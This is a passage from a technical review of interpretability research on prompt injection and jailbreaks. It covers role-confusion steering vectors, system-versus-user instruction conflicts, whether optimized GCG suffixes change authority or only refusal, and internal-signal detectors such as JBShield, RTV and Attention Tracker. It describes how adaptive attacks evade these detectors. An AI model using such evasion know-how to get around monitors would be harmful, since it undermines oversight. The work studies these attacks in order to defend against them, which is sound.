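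This looks like the specific effect that Mogford couldn't obtain, but it is strange for a direction that encodes role. Both prompts were genuine user requests, so if the direction represented only whether text is an instruction, they should have had nearly the same value along it, and copying that value should have done almost nothing. The direction evidently also reflects what the model is about to do, possibly because Yu and colleagues built it from pairs of messages in which one called for carrying out a command and the other for a summary. They state that the patch tests sensitivity to the direction and doesn't isolate a difference in role.

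They also swapped activations between successful and failed simulated attacks. At layer 20, inserting an activation from a successful attack raised the success rate of previously failed attacks to 65.4%, compared with 5.6% to 7.5% in the controls. The reverse swap lowered the success rate of previously successful attacks to 15.2%. Random disturbance can't explain these results, but a full swap transfers everything that differs between the two runs, including any decision to comply that the model has already computed.

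### Steering with a vector from role declarations

A later steering study on gpt-oss-20b used declarations of role to build an intervention strong enough to change the model's behavior. The researchers placed the same injected command in a web page, after text declaring that the command came from either a user or a tool. For each version, they averaged the layer 11 activations at the command's tokens, then subtracted the tool average from the user average.

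Adding this vector to injections with a tool declaration raised the attack's success rate from near zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from injections with a user declaration lowered the rate to almost zero. The user score three layers later moved in the same direction as the success rate. Each setting had 50 trials, so the sampling error on a rate of 80% is about 11 percentage points either way, far too small to explain the change. Random vectors, tested in 20 trials per setting, did not have the same effect.

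This overcomes the main weakness of Mogford's experiments. Damage can easily stop an attack, but it is very unlikely to make an agent find a hidden file and upload it, because that takes several correct steps. The wording can't explain the extra successes either, since the text was identical with and without steering. The study therefore shows that declarations change something in the activations, before the agent responds, that can control whether it obeys the command. That counts strongly against the idea that declarations affect compliance only through a route that bypasses these activations.

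It is less clear that the vector represents role. Subtracting the averages removes what the two versions share, such as the command itself, but leaves every difference that comes with labeling the text as a user's instead of a tool's. These differences include the represented source, whether the text is a request to act on or a result to read, and perhaps whether a reply should come next, because user messages normally call for one. The vector could also contain an early sign of compliance, if the model was more inclined to comply with the user version from the start. The comparison with random vectors doesn't rule out any of these, because a random vector wouldn't carry them either.

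The vector may raise the user score through one component and compliance through another, so the rise in the score doesn't establish that a change in the represented source causes compliance. Yu and colleagues' method, which tests the component along a probe's direction separately from the rest of the vector, would show whether the same component does both. Another test could use a vector from two frames that name the same source but present the command as an instruction in one and as quoted material in the other. If that vector worked just as well, the attack could succeed without changing the represented source.

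The neutral web text that Ye and colleagues used for their probes would give a better role vector. The difference between the text's activations in real user tags and in real tool tags would not reflect a command or compliance with one. If adding that vector to an injected command's activations made the agent obey, the evidence that role confusion causes obedience would be much stronger. The result would also matter for defenses. If an agent obeys because it represents a web page as the user's words, getting it to identify the source correctly might make it safe. But if the vector changes only whether text counts as an instruction, the agent could identify the web page correctly and still upload the file.

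## How models settle conflicts between system and user instructions

Role probes estimate which source a model attributes text to, but a model can identify a system message correctly and still follow the user. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rank system instructions above user instructions in plain, harmless conflicts. In one, the system message asks for at least 10 sentences and the user asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five.

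One study combined 100 tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints, on things like length, language and capital letters. It tested each pair twice, swapping which constraint came from the system and which from the user. When given only one constraint, six models from 2024 followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the system and user disagreed, the models followed the system less often, with averages from 10% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's constraint helped somewhat, but the best result was 64%.

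Models' preferences about content explain part of this. When Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message and gave neither priority, every model preferred lowercase to capitals and at least 10 sentences to fewer than five. A model with a strong preference will therefore seem to obey whichever instruction matches what it would have written anyway.

Claims about status in the text influenced the model more than roles did. The researchers put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-status source among replies that satisfied exactly one constraint.

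| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social rankings from ordinary text in pre-training, and learn system and user roles mainly in later training.

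### Probes for the winning instruction

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, expanded these conflicts to 120,000 prompts. Zeng recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each prompt and trained probes to predict whether the reply would satisfy the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither.

The probes scored above 0.89 on AUC, which here is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct label a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would score 0.5, but Zeng pooled the three outcomes, which makes high scores easier to reach when one outcome is common. For example, if 80% of replies followed the user, 10% the system and 10% neither, a classifier that assigned those probabilities to every prompt would score 0.85. The activations do contain some information about the outcome, because the score rose sharply over the first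 10 or so layers, whereas a constant guess would score the same at every layer.

The probes for system-user conflicts were nearly orthogonal to those for social cues, while the probes for the three social cues resembled one another. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict separately. But the prompts also differed in format, since only the system-user conflicts had an instruction in the system message.

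Zeng then tried to transfer the model's deference to social cues using a steering vector, calculated as the average activation on majority-versus-minority prompts minus the average on system-user prompts. Zeng reports that adding the vector strengthened instruction-following regardless of role, and the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* suggests that it boosted whichever instruction the model already preferred.

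The evidence for this is a handful of examples, and random vectors also had effects. In one example, the system prompt told the model to use the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user told it to use the word fewer than two times. With strong steering, the model used it 20 times. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, the steered model used it 339 times, in a reply that was mostly repetition. A vector that makes the model repeat itself could explain both results.

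### The System Authority Delta

To tell whether the system role itself has any effect, researchers need to know what a model does with the same two instructions when neither has a higher role. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a test of eight models. The test uses 41 pairs of opposing constraints, such as replying in JSON (a structured data format) or in plain English, and code checks which one each reply followed. The models followed single constraints at least 94% of the time, but when two constraints conflicted, they followed the system instruction 10% to 96% of the time.

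The System Authority Delta, or SAD, is

SAD = S − F

where S is the share of replies that follow the system's instruction when the user gives the opposite one, with both plainly worded. F is the share that follow the first instruction when both are in a single user message. A positive SAD means that an instruction does better in the system message than as the first of two instructions from the user.

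Llama 3.1 8B has a SAD of −0.29, meaning that it follows an instruction 29 percentage points less often in the system message than as the first of two user instructions. For instance, if it followed the first user instruction 40% of the time, it would follow the same instruction in the system message only 11% of the time. The 40% is hypothetical, and the model's published compliance rate of 10% isn't the system-message rate used in SAD because it covers many wordings. Since the system-message rate can't be below zero, the model must follow the first user instruction at least 29% of the time.

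| Model | SAD |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Gemma 3 27B has no separate system role. Its chat template puts system text in the user's turn, so one would expect a value near zero.

A negative SAD doesn't have to mean that a model gives the system role less authority, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call models with clearly negative values "anti-hierarchy". Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, note that this comparison changes the role and also splits one message into two. To measure the effect of splitting alone, they gave 14 newer open models two conflicting lines, both in the user role. The models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time when both lines were in one message,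 but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The drop ranged from 20 to 61 percentage points, so splitting the message could account for all of Llama's −0.29, although Laddha and colleagues didn't test a Llama model.

Positive SAD values are more convincing because splitting the message should lower SAD. When Laddha and colleagues split the message on gpt-oss-20b, the first line's share fell from 76% to 53%, yet the model's SAD is +0.20. They also sent the same labeled policy as either a system-level message or a user message, always first and in its own message. The system-level role raised the policy's success in formatting tasks by 11 to 14 points on the two gpt-oss models, but lowered it on the Qwen models across all tasks combined. At least some models therefore respond to the role itself. A better baseline for SAD would put the two instructions in separate user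 messages.

### What the prompt alone predicts

Balp-Straffon and colleagues next trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, using equal numbers of system wins and user wins. The best probe predicted the winner with 97% accuracy. To see how much of this accuracy came from the activations, they trained another classifier on a description of the prompt: which conflict it contained, how each side worded its instruction, and which instruction was in the system message. That classifier reached 80%. The probes were also more accurate than the description-based classifier on Qwen 2.5 7B (95% against 75%) and gpt-oss-20b (93% against 77%).

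The 80% probably understates how well a description of the prompt can predict the outcome, because the classifier adds a separate effect for each item in the description and can't use combinations of items. Suppose a model always follows an instruction to write in lowercase, even when another instruction requires capitals. It then follows the system message only when that message contains the lowercase instruction. Knowing that the conflict is about capitals isn't enough to predict which message the model follows. Knowing whether the system message contains the first or second option in the pair isn't enough either, if the preferred option is listed first in some pairs and second in others. Together, the two facts predict every outcome without any information from the activations. Geng and colleagues found that models do have such preferences, so a fairer baseline would include a separate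 term for each arrangement of each conflict.

There is also little evidence that models have a general signal for which instruction wins, one that works across different kinds of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of constraint and tested them on others. On Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy fell from 68% within a category to chance level, 50%, across categories. On gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 65% to 56%. A probe that detected the relative authority of system and user should have done better on new kinds of conflict.

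### Why accurate probes point in different directions

The researchers built probes in three ways. The first and simplest used the difference between the average activations for system wins and user wins, and reached 81% on Llama. The second corrected that difference for the variation within each group and gave the 97% result. The third, logistic regression, reached 92%. But the directions they found had little in common. The average cosine was 0.02 between the first and second, 0.07 between the first and third, and 0.30 between the second and third.

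The formulas for the first two methods help explain this. Let d be the difference between the two averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each group. The corrected direction is

w = Σ⁻¹ d

If the coordinates vary independently, this means dividing each coordinate of d by its variance, so a small difference in a coordinate that varies little can outweigh a large difference in a noisy one.

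For example, let d = (9, 1), with standard deviations of 5 and 0.3 within each group. Dividing by the variances, 25 and 0.09, gives w ≈ (0.36, 11.1). The cosine between d and w is about 0.14. If the activations are normally distributed, a classifier that uses d is right 82% of the time and one that uses w is right 97%. d points mostly along the first coordinate, which changes most, while w points mostly along the second, which best separates the groups. With thousands of coordinates, the two directions can be even closer to perpendicular.

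*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w a filter and d a pattern. A concept is easiest to read along the filter, but activations move along the pattern when the concept changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that this is why reading and steering can favor different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found no significant correlation between how well groups separate along the two directions.

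This weakens Zeng's conclusion that the representations are separate. Even two accurate probes for the same outcome can be nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero between two probes doesn't show that the model uses different representations. The resemblance among the social-cue probes is still informative, because Zeng used the same method for every kind of conflict.

### Reading the outcome and changing it

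Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to use steering to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the system instruction. They used four conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested both arrangements of each, with 96 replies per arrangement, and calculated compliance only among coherent replies. This filter matters because one setting seemed to give 27.6% compliance even though 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

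Without steering, the model followed the system instruction 13.2% of the time. Steering with the corrected difference, which separated the two outcomes best, raised this rate only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The researchers also trained one logistic regression probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions. Steering with the average raised the rate to 53.0%.

In the two-number example, adding w leaves out most of the change that normally goes with the outcome. Steering along a role probe's direction may have done the same in Mogford's experiments. A large push also takes the second coordinate far outside its normal range, which could disrupt the model. But this doesn't explain why the average of four logistic regression probes worked, since those probes are filters too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues don't report steering with the plain difference of averages, which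 should work well if the distinction between filters and patterns is what matters.

Averaging may have helped by keeping what the four probes share. At a lower strength, the individual probes gave compliance rates of 11% to 26%, while their average gave 39.5%. Suppose each probe has length 1, with a component of 0.5 along a shared direction and the rest along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Averaging shrinks the separate parts relative to the shared one, so after rescaling to length 1, the average has a component of 0.76 along the shared direction. A single probe trained on all four conflicts at once pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. The researchers think this happened because the conflicts with the largest differences dominated that probe.

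Even much stronger control wouldn't show that someone had found a representation of authority. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the system from 6.8% to 83.5% on Geng and colleagues' conflicts without looking for an authority direction. They found attention heads through which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's to the first token of the reply. In those heads, they scaled up the vectors copied from the system's instruction and scaled down those from the user's. The method can also be reversed. When a CEO and an intern gave conflicting instructions within one user message, weakening the CEO's instruction and strengthening the intern's lowered obedience to the CEO from 42.1% to 14.9%. The researchers decide in advance which text should win, so the method can work whether or not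 the model represents either source as having authority. They leave open whether the heads form a circuit for ranking roles.

### Authority or the coming reply

At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to choose the first token of its reply. If the system instruction is to start with "Hello" and the user instruction is to start with "Greetings", the model follows the system instruction exactly when its reply starts with "Hello". A probe that predicts which instruction the model will follow may therefore be detecting the reply the model is preparing. Yu and colleagues' direction for separating instructions from data raised a similar doubt, because it also seemed to reflect what the model was about to do.

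Swapping the instructions helps, because a reply of "Hello" then means that the user has won. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did swap them, but they balanced system and user wins over the whole dataset, which doesn't ensure a balance within each conflict. A stricter test would use equal numbers of these four kinds of trial:

| System asks for | User asks for | Reply begins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
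| Hello | Greetings | Hello | system |
| Hello | Greetings | Greetings | user |
| Greetings | Hello | Greetings | system |
| Greetings | Hello | Hello | user |

To test whether a probe detects authority or only the coming reply, researchers could hold the reply fixed and vary whose instruction it follows. A probe that reads only the reply would then give the same score whether the model outputs "Hello" to follow the system instruction or the user's. A probe that reads only the arrangement of the prompt would also do no better than chance. A probe could still combine the two, so researchers would need to train it on some conflicts and test it on others, where the combinations it had learned would not help. The poor transfer between categories on Qwen and gpt-oss suggests that existing probes would struggle on this test.

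A probe that passes this test might be detecting the system message's authority or only the model's decision to follow it. Authority should be detectable before the model has a conflict to resolve. On Qwen and gpt-oss, probes were highly accurate whenever researchers trained and tested them at the same position, including the end of the system message. At that point the model hasn't processed the user's instruction, so the probe must be relying on the system text alone, perhaps on which constraint it contains. Probes trained there did no better than chance at later positions, and neither did probes trained at later positions and tested there. These results therefore give no sign of a single authority signal that the model forms while processing the system message and reuses when it replies.

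The steering results allow a similar check. If the averaged vector makes the model favor system instructions, it should do so whichever of the two conflicting instructions is in the system message. It did for lists and opening words, where compliance exceeded 65% in all four cases. In the JSON conflict, compliance reached 85% when the system instruction was to use plain English but stayed near zero when it was to use JSON. In the tense conflict, compliance reached 95% when the system instruction was to use the present tense but stayed near zero when it was to use the past. In those two conflicts, the vector may just push the model toward plain English and away from the past tense, regardless of which message contains the instruction. The 95% may also be too high, because the scoring code counted some future-tense replies as present. The results for lists and opening words are better evidence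 that the vector makes the model favor an instruction because it comes from the system, but they cover only two conflicts on one small model.

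## Whether suffixes change authority or only refusal

In the standard suffix experiment, the harmful request and the suffix both come from the user, so the model can comply without mistaking who wrote them. A successful suffix therefore doesn't by itself show that the model misjudged anyone's authority. By contrast, an agent that obeys a command in a web page has given the page more authority than it should have, whatever the reason.

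### Three explanations and their predictions

A suffix might only lower refusal, so that the model answers a request it still attributes to the user. It might outweigh other text, including any system prompt, by supplying most of the information that reaches the final template tokens. Or it might lead the model to attribute some text to a more trusted source, such as the system prompt or the model's own reasoning. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the refusal direction, the dominance score (the suffix's share of an attention layer's output) and a role probe.

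| The suffix... | Refusal direction | Dominance score | Role probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers refusal | signal falls | no firm prediction | no change |
| drowns out other text | signal falls if the displaced text was feeding it | suffix high, request and system prompt low | no change |
| makes text seem more trusted | signal may fall as a result | no firm prediction | suffix or later tokens score as system or reasoning text |

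A weak refusal signal is compatible with every row in the table. High dominance best fits the drowning-out explanation, but a suffix could also be dominant because the model represents it as a system message. Of the three measurements, only the role probe would distinguish this error about the source from the other explanations.

No published study seems to have run role probes on optimized token strings. Ye and colleagues tested readable text that imitated or declared a role, and they say it is an open question whether other kinds of attack also work through role confusion.

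### Where a mistaken source could appear

A role probe would give the request's tokens the same user score with or without a suffix after them. If the model misidentifies the source, the error must appear at the suffix tokens or the template tokens that follow.

The suffix's own tokens might score as system text, and the model might then treat them as a kind of permission. Or the template tokens might record that the request is authorized. Role probes may miss the second case, because they estimate the role of the token they are applied to, not the standing of an earlier request. Yu and colleagues' probe for telling instructions from data is closer to what is needed, because it reads the last token before the model acts.

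Injected commands raise the same problem. Ye and colleagues measured the user score of a command's own tokens, and only the words before the command could affect that score. A suffix placed after the command would leave the score unchanged even if the suffix made the agent obey.

The probe may also be unreliable on gibberish, because it assigns even meaningless text to some role. Many suffixes contain fragments of code, which might score as tool output just because tools often return code. A high score for one role would mean little unless similar random strings scored lower.

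### Suffixes and the system prompt

Drowning out other text would be relevant to authority if it weakened the system prompt. Ben-Tov and colleagues have indirect evidence that suffixes weaken other parts of the prompt as well as the request. They found that the request and suffix had a higher combined dominance with GCG suffixes than with other kinds. Since all dominance scores add up to 1, everything else in the prompt must have contributed less. The researchers suggest that GCG suffixes also suppress the template tokens that come before the request.

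This is weak evidence about system prompts, because Gemma 2 has no system role and "the rest" is only formatting. That formatting includes the first token of the text, a common attention sink that could lose influence without the model losing any information. It also includes the tokens that open the user's turn, which mark the role. But those tokens have already affected the request's activations, so information about the role can also reach the reply through the request.

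*AttnGCG* found that attacks tended to be weaker when the model paid more attention to a safety system prompt. This also fits the idea that suffixes work by drawing attention away from the system prompt. But a model might attend to the system prompt because it is already going to refuse.

### The system prompt in a jailbreak circuit

Mehrbod and colleagues looked for the circuit, or small set of connections, behind Llama 2 7B Chat's agreeable opening. The attacks they gave the model began with a one-line system prompt asking it to be helpful, respectful and honest. They used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 50 to test it.

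They tried two methods. Edge attribution patching estimates how much the loss would change if a connection were switched off. If e is the activation passing along the connection and L is the loss on the agreeable opening, then

change in L ≈ −e · (∂L/∂e)

The estimate is quick enough to cover all 1.6 million connections, but it scores each one separately. Circuits built this way from fewer than 10% of the connections reproduced the opening poorly. Training a mask over all the connections at once, with a penalty for each connection kept, worked better.

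To draw the circuit, Mehrbod and colleagues kept only 0.05% of the connections, about 800. They ranked the components by the total strength of their connections and, for the top ones, listed the two tokens that produced the largest activations. These tokens came from the system prompt, the request and the suffix. The researchers say the important components attend to all three at once. They take this as support for the hypothesis that jailbreaks exploit competing objectives, namely safety constraints and the jailbreak's instructions.

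The diagram is weak evidence for that. "Attend" is loose, because the components include the small networks between attention layers, which process one position at a time and can't attend to anything. There is also no comparison with failed suffixes or harmless requests, where the components might respond to all three parts of the prompt too. Even a strong response to the system prompt could make compliance more likely, since that prompt includes an instruction to be helpful.

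Still, if the list is a fair guide, some information from the system prompt was present in the circuit during successful attacks. That counts against the idea that suffixes completely suppress information from the system prompt. It doesn't show whether the model gave the system prompt any priority.

The ablation results don't distinguish between the explanations either. Removing a larger circuit brought back more refusals than forcing a random first token did, but it could have worked by restoring the refusal signal, weakening the suffix's influence or correcting a mistake about the source of the text. With only 50 test prompts, the advantage on requests about hacking and theft was also barely larger than its margin of error.

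### Optimized strings in untrusted text

To learn whether optimized strings affect authority, researchers need to put them in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, included GCG-style strings among their injections and measured attention just before the model replied. For each attention head, they calculated

ρ = (attention to the instruction) / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

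leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low ρ means that the head attends mostly to the untrusted data. They trained one probe on these ratios to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it. On Qwen3 8B, the detection probe used about 10 heads and the other usually used 100 to 300, with little overlap.

Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection and following it are distinct processes. The separate sets of attention heads they found support this only moderately, because their training method favors small sets and may pick only one of two heads that carry the same information. The head counts also describe injections in general, not GCG-style strings. The larger problem for the question of authority is that ρ measures competition for attention, and a model could attend mostly to the data while still correctly representing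 it as data.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) gives behavioral evidence from attacks on a different kind of model. Its target is Jev, a commercial model that makes decisions and writes no text. A developer supplies a question with a set of possible answers, an application supplies a document in a separate field, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. The question is trusted, much like a system message, while the document is untrusted, much like a tool's output.

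Jev treats the question and document fields differently. When the researchers put a request for the wrong answer in the question, the probability of the right answer fell by 8.4 percentage points. Putting the same request in the document changed that probability by less than 0.3 points. In 10,240 tests, no command or other common injection in a document changed a correct answer. But optimized suffixes, one for each dataset, changed the answer for 43% of documents that weren't used to optimize them.

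Liu and colleagues considered two explanations. Jev might be obeying the suffix as an instruction, or certain words in a certain order might push it toward one answer regardless of what they ask for. Several results favor the second:

- In a repeat of the test, the original suffixes changed 46% of answers, but none when their tokens were shuffled.
- On two datasets, suffixes optimized for a yes-or-no question changed 72% of those answers but had no effect when the question was multiple choice. A model obeying an instruction should have changed both.
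- Warning Jev in the trusted question to ignore any instructions in the document didn't help. The suffixes then changed 59% of answers. The researchers found that the warning shared words with some suffixes and seemed to complete their pattern.

The idea that Jev mistook the suffixes for part of the trusted question is also a poor explanation. An explicit request never changed an answer even when it was in the question, so a command in the document would have needed more authority than the question has. But the suffixes aren't commands, and Jev might still read some of them as part of the question. Moving the same suffixes into the question would help test this. The comparison with chat models is also limited, because Jev doesn't refuse requests and outsiders can't inspect its activations. Still, the study is good evidence that an optimized string in low-authority text can control a decision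 without the model obeying it as an instruction.

### Attention and role in readable injections

Gupta and Tembey used role probes to score injections written in ordinary language, and they also measured attention on the same injections. For each measure, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

| Measure | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
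|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifted to the untrusted text | 95% | 69% | 89% | 64% |
| System score of the untrusted text | 82% | 63% | 80% | 76% |

Attention distinguished successful attacks from failed ones more clearly, especially on Gemma. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) also found that successful injections drew more attention than failed ones in the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5 27B.

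A model has to read a command to carry it out, so attention to the command should rise in successful attacks even if they succeed because the model mistakes the command's source. The rise therefore doesn't show that the attacks work by drawing attention away from the user's instructions. The comparison may also underrate the role probe, because Gupta and Tembey used the system score, and many injections imitate a user.

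### A test that would separate the explanations

The test should vary both whether a command is harmful and where it comes from.

| | Harmful command | Harmless command |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | tests refusal | control |
| In tool output | tests refusal and authority | tests authority |

The most informative case is a harmless command in tool output, such as a web page that tells an agent to end its summary with a certain word. The agent would do this if the user asked, so it has no reason to refuse the command as harmful. Researchers could take suffixes that work on harmful user requests and append them to this command. If a suffix only lowers refusal of harmful content, the agent should be no more likely to obey. If the suffix makes the agent neglect other text, the agent may neglect the user's task, but it has no obvious reason to follow the page's command, which it would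 neglect too. If the suffix makes the page's text seem more trusted, the agent should obey more often. However, resisting injections might also depend on the refusal direction, so researchers would need to measure that direction here too.

Some of the material already exists. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, appends GCG suffixes to injected commands. The test would compare four kinds of string with the same number of tokens:

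- optimized suffixes
- the same suffixes with their tokens shuffled
- random tokens
- readable text that imitates a trusted role

The strings need to match in length and position so that a probe can't use those differences to tell them apart. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows that in standard datasets, probes can rely on position, length or formatting instead of the injection itself. Its remedy is to add clean copies of the same conversations, along with harmless text in the attack's format.

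Researchers would apply one role probe to all the strings and to the tokens after them. They should also try each string before the command, where it can affect the command's role score. Ye and colleagues' results with forged reasoning suggest how large a shift to expect. The forged text averaged a reasoning score of 79%, compared with 29% for a plainly worded version, and attack success fell from 61% to 10% with the plain wording. If optimized strings worked just as often but scored like their shuffled versions, they would be unlikely to work by making the model misidentify the source of the text.

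A difference in scores would still need a causal check by steering. Yu and colleagues used an edit that could serve here. For an activation h, a direction d of length 1 and a typical harmless projection m, it is

h′ = h − λ · max(0, h · d − m) · d

where λ sets the strength. The edit leaves an activation alone unless it extends further along d than harmless text usually does. For this test, d should come from neutral text in different role tags, so that it doesn't already reflect obedience.

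Their experiments also show how a negative result could mislead. On 240 simulated attacks on an agent, editing along a direction that separates instructions from data barely changed the success rate, from 34.6% to 33.8%. This may be because the model's representation of a text's source doesn't matter in these attacks, or because the direction captured it poorly. Editing along a direction computed from earlier successful and failed attacks lowered the rate to 21.2%, but that direction could reflect anything that accompanies success.

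Strings that imitate a role would help test whether optimized strings work by making the model mistake the source of an instruction. If the edit stops the imitation strings from working but not the optimized ones, the optimized strings probably don't depend on a mistaken source. If it stops both, and random edits of the same size stop neither, a mistaken source becomes much more likely. If it stops neither, the test has failed and provides no evidence about optimized strings. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% would take about 200 trials for each kind of string, preferably using many separately optimized suffixes.

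A simpler experiment could use Llama 2 7B with its refusal direction removed. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, the default system prompt still stopped this model from answering most harmful requests. If adding GCG suffixes made the model comply much more often, the suffixes would have to do more than reduce refusal along that direction. Repeating the test without the system prompt would show whether the extra effect depends on overcoming that prompt.

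## Detecting attacks from internal signals

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows whether suffixes change authority or only refusal. It just needs an internal signal that attacks change and ordinary prompts don't. Researchers have built detectors on several such signals:

| What the detector reads | What triggers an alarm | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the refusal direction at several layers | A pattern unlike that of ordinary harmless or harmful prompts | Jailbreaks, including suffixes |
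| Attention to the original instruction | Unusually little attention to it | Prompt injections |
| Activations that separate the original task from an injected one | Signs that the model is carrying out the injected task | Prompt injections |

Most papers rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5.

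### Refusal signals across layers

JBShield, an earlier jailbreak detector, computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. It raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported that adaptive GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar retested JBShield with their own adaptive attack. Across five settings, an average of 46% of the suffixes produced a harmful answer without triggering the detector, and 53% did in the attack's most successful setting. The jailbreak score was always above its threshold, but the harm score almost never was, and JBShield raises an alarm only when both are. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't fix this.

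Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), computes the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions. That gives a profile f of 15 numbers for each prompt. RTV measures how unusual the profile is with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

where μ is the average profile of a reference group and Σ is the group's covariance matrix. A deviation counts for more if it goes against the way the numbers usually vary together. For example, suppose the cosines at two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8. A prompt that is 0.1 above average at both layers has a distance of about 1.1. A prompt that is 0.1 above average at one layer and 0.1 below at the other has a distance of about 3.2.

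RTV measures a prompt's distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of harmful ones, and uses the smaller distance. A plainly harmful request therefore shouldn't raise an alarm, which is reasonable because the model should refuse it anyway. The suffixes that defeated JBShield stood out because they fit neither group. Their cosines were between those of the two groups at layer 18 but moved toward the harmful group by layer 32.

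RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 against these suffixes. It caught all 164 of them at a 5% false alarm rate and 81% at a 1% rate. At the 5% rate, it also caught 88% of ordinary GCG attacks, but only 72% and 58% of attacks from two methods that write readable jailbreaks. JBShield did better on GCG and both of those methods but, unlike RTV, needed examples of each kind of attack for calibration.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as much computation as the one against JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's goals of suppressing refusal and matching the profile of a harmless prompt. But harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, and the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied lowered the refusal signal to about the harmless level. The reported cosines are also lower for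 harmful prompts than for harmless ones, the reverse of what the definition of the refusal direction implies. The sign doesn't affect the distances, but it makes the explanation harder to accept. The attack may be difficult simply because it has to match 15 related numbers at once.

All of these tests used one model, and a different search might do better than 7%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rates of existing jailbreak detectors to near zero. Harmless prompts that looked malicious also caused many false alarms.

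### Attention to the original instruction

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) observed that during a prompt injection, some heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. To find these heads, they ran models on 30 random sentences, with and without a simple command to ignore the instruction. They kept only the heads whose attention to the instruction fell by much more than its normal variation when the command was added. In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3% of the heads qualified.

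The detector averages these heads' attention from the last token of the prompt to the instruction, and flags the prompt if the average is too low. It needs no extra run of the model. On two benchmarks and five small models, its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00. Hung and colleagues argued that the same heads would work across datasets.

Later tests support this only for some kinds of prompt. Kawasaki and Lee (2026) ran the detector on the same five models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short, single-turn prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long tool outputs. On AgentDojo, attention to the instruction was about the same with and without an attack.

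One reason may be how the detector selects heads. On AgentDojo, about 42% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B attended more to the instruction during attacks, and Attention Tracker excludes these heads. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the plain average with a weighted sum that can use heads of both kinds. They weighted each head by the difference between its average scores for attacks and harmless prompts, divided by the variance of its scores. If the heads vary independently, this is the same kind of filter as the corrected difference in the probes for instruction conflicts.

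The new version reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained on that dataset, compared with 0.62 for the original. It reached only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on other datasets. The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo sample had just 51 cases, but the heads that mattered on AgentDojo had little in common with those that mattered on the other datasets.

Gupta and Tembey had better results with an adapted Attention Tracker, which was their best detector of successful attacks on both models. Their prompts put the task and the untrusted content in separate, labeled fields, which may have made a shift in attention easier to measure than it would be in a long agent session.

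Adaptive attacks are a further problem. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) optimized injections to evade Attention Tracker, and every injection that evaded it also made the model give the attacker's intended response. An injection can therefore succeed without the large drop in these heads' attention to the instruction that commonly accompanies attacks.

### Which task the model is carrying out

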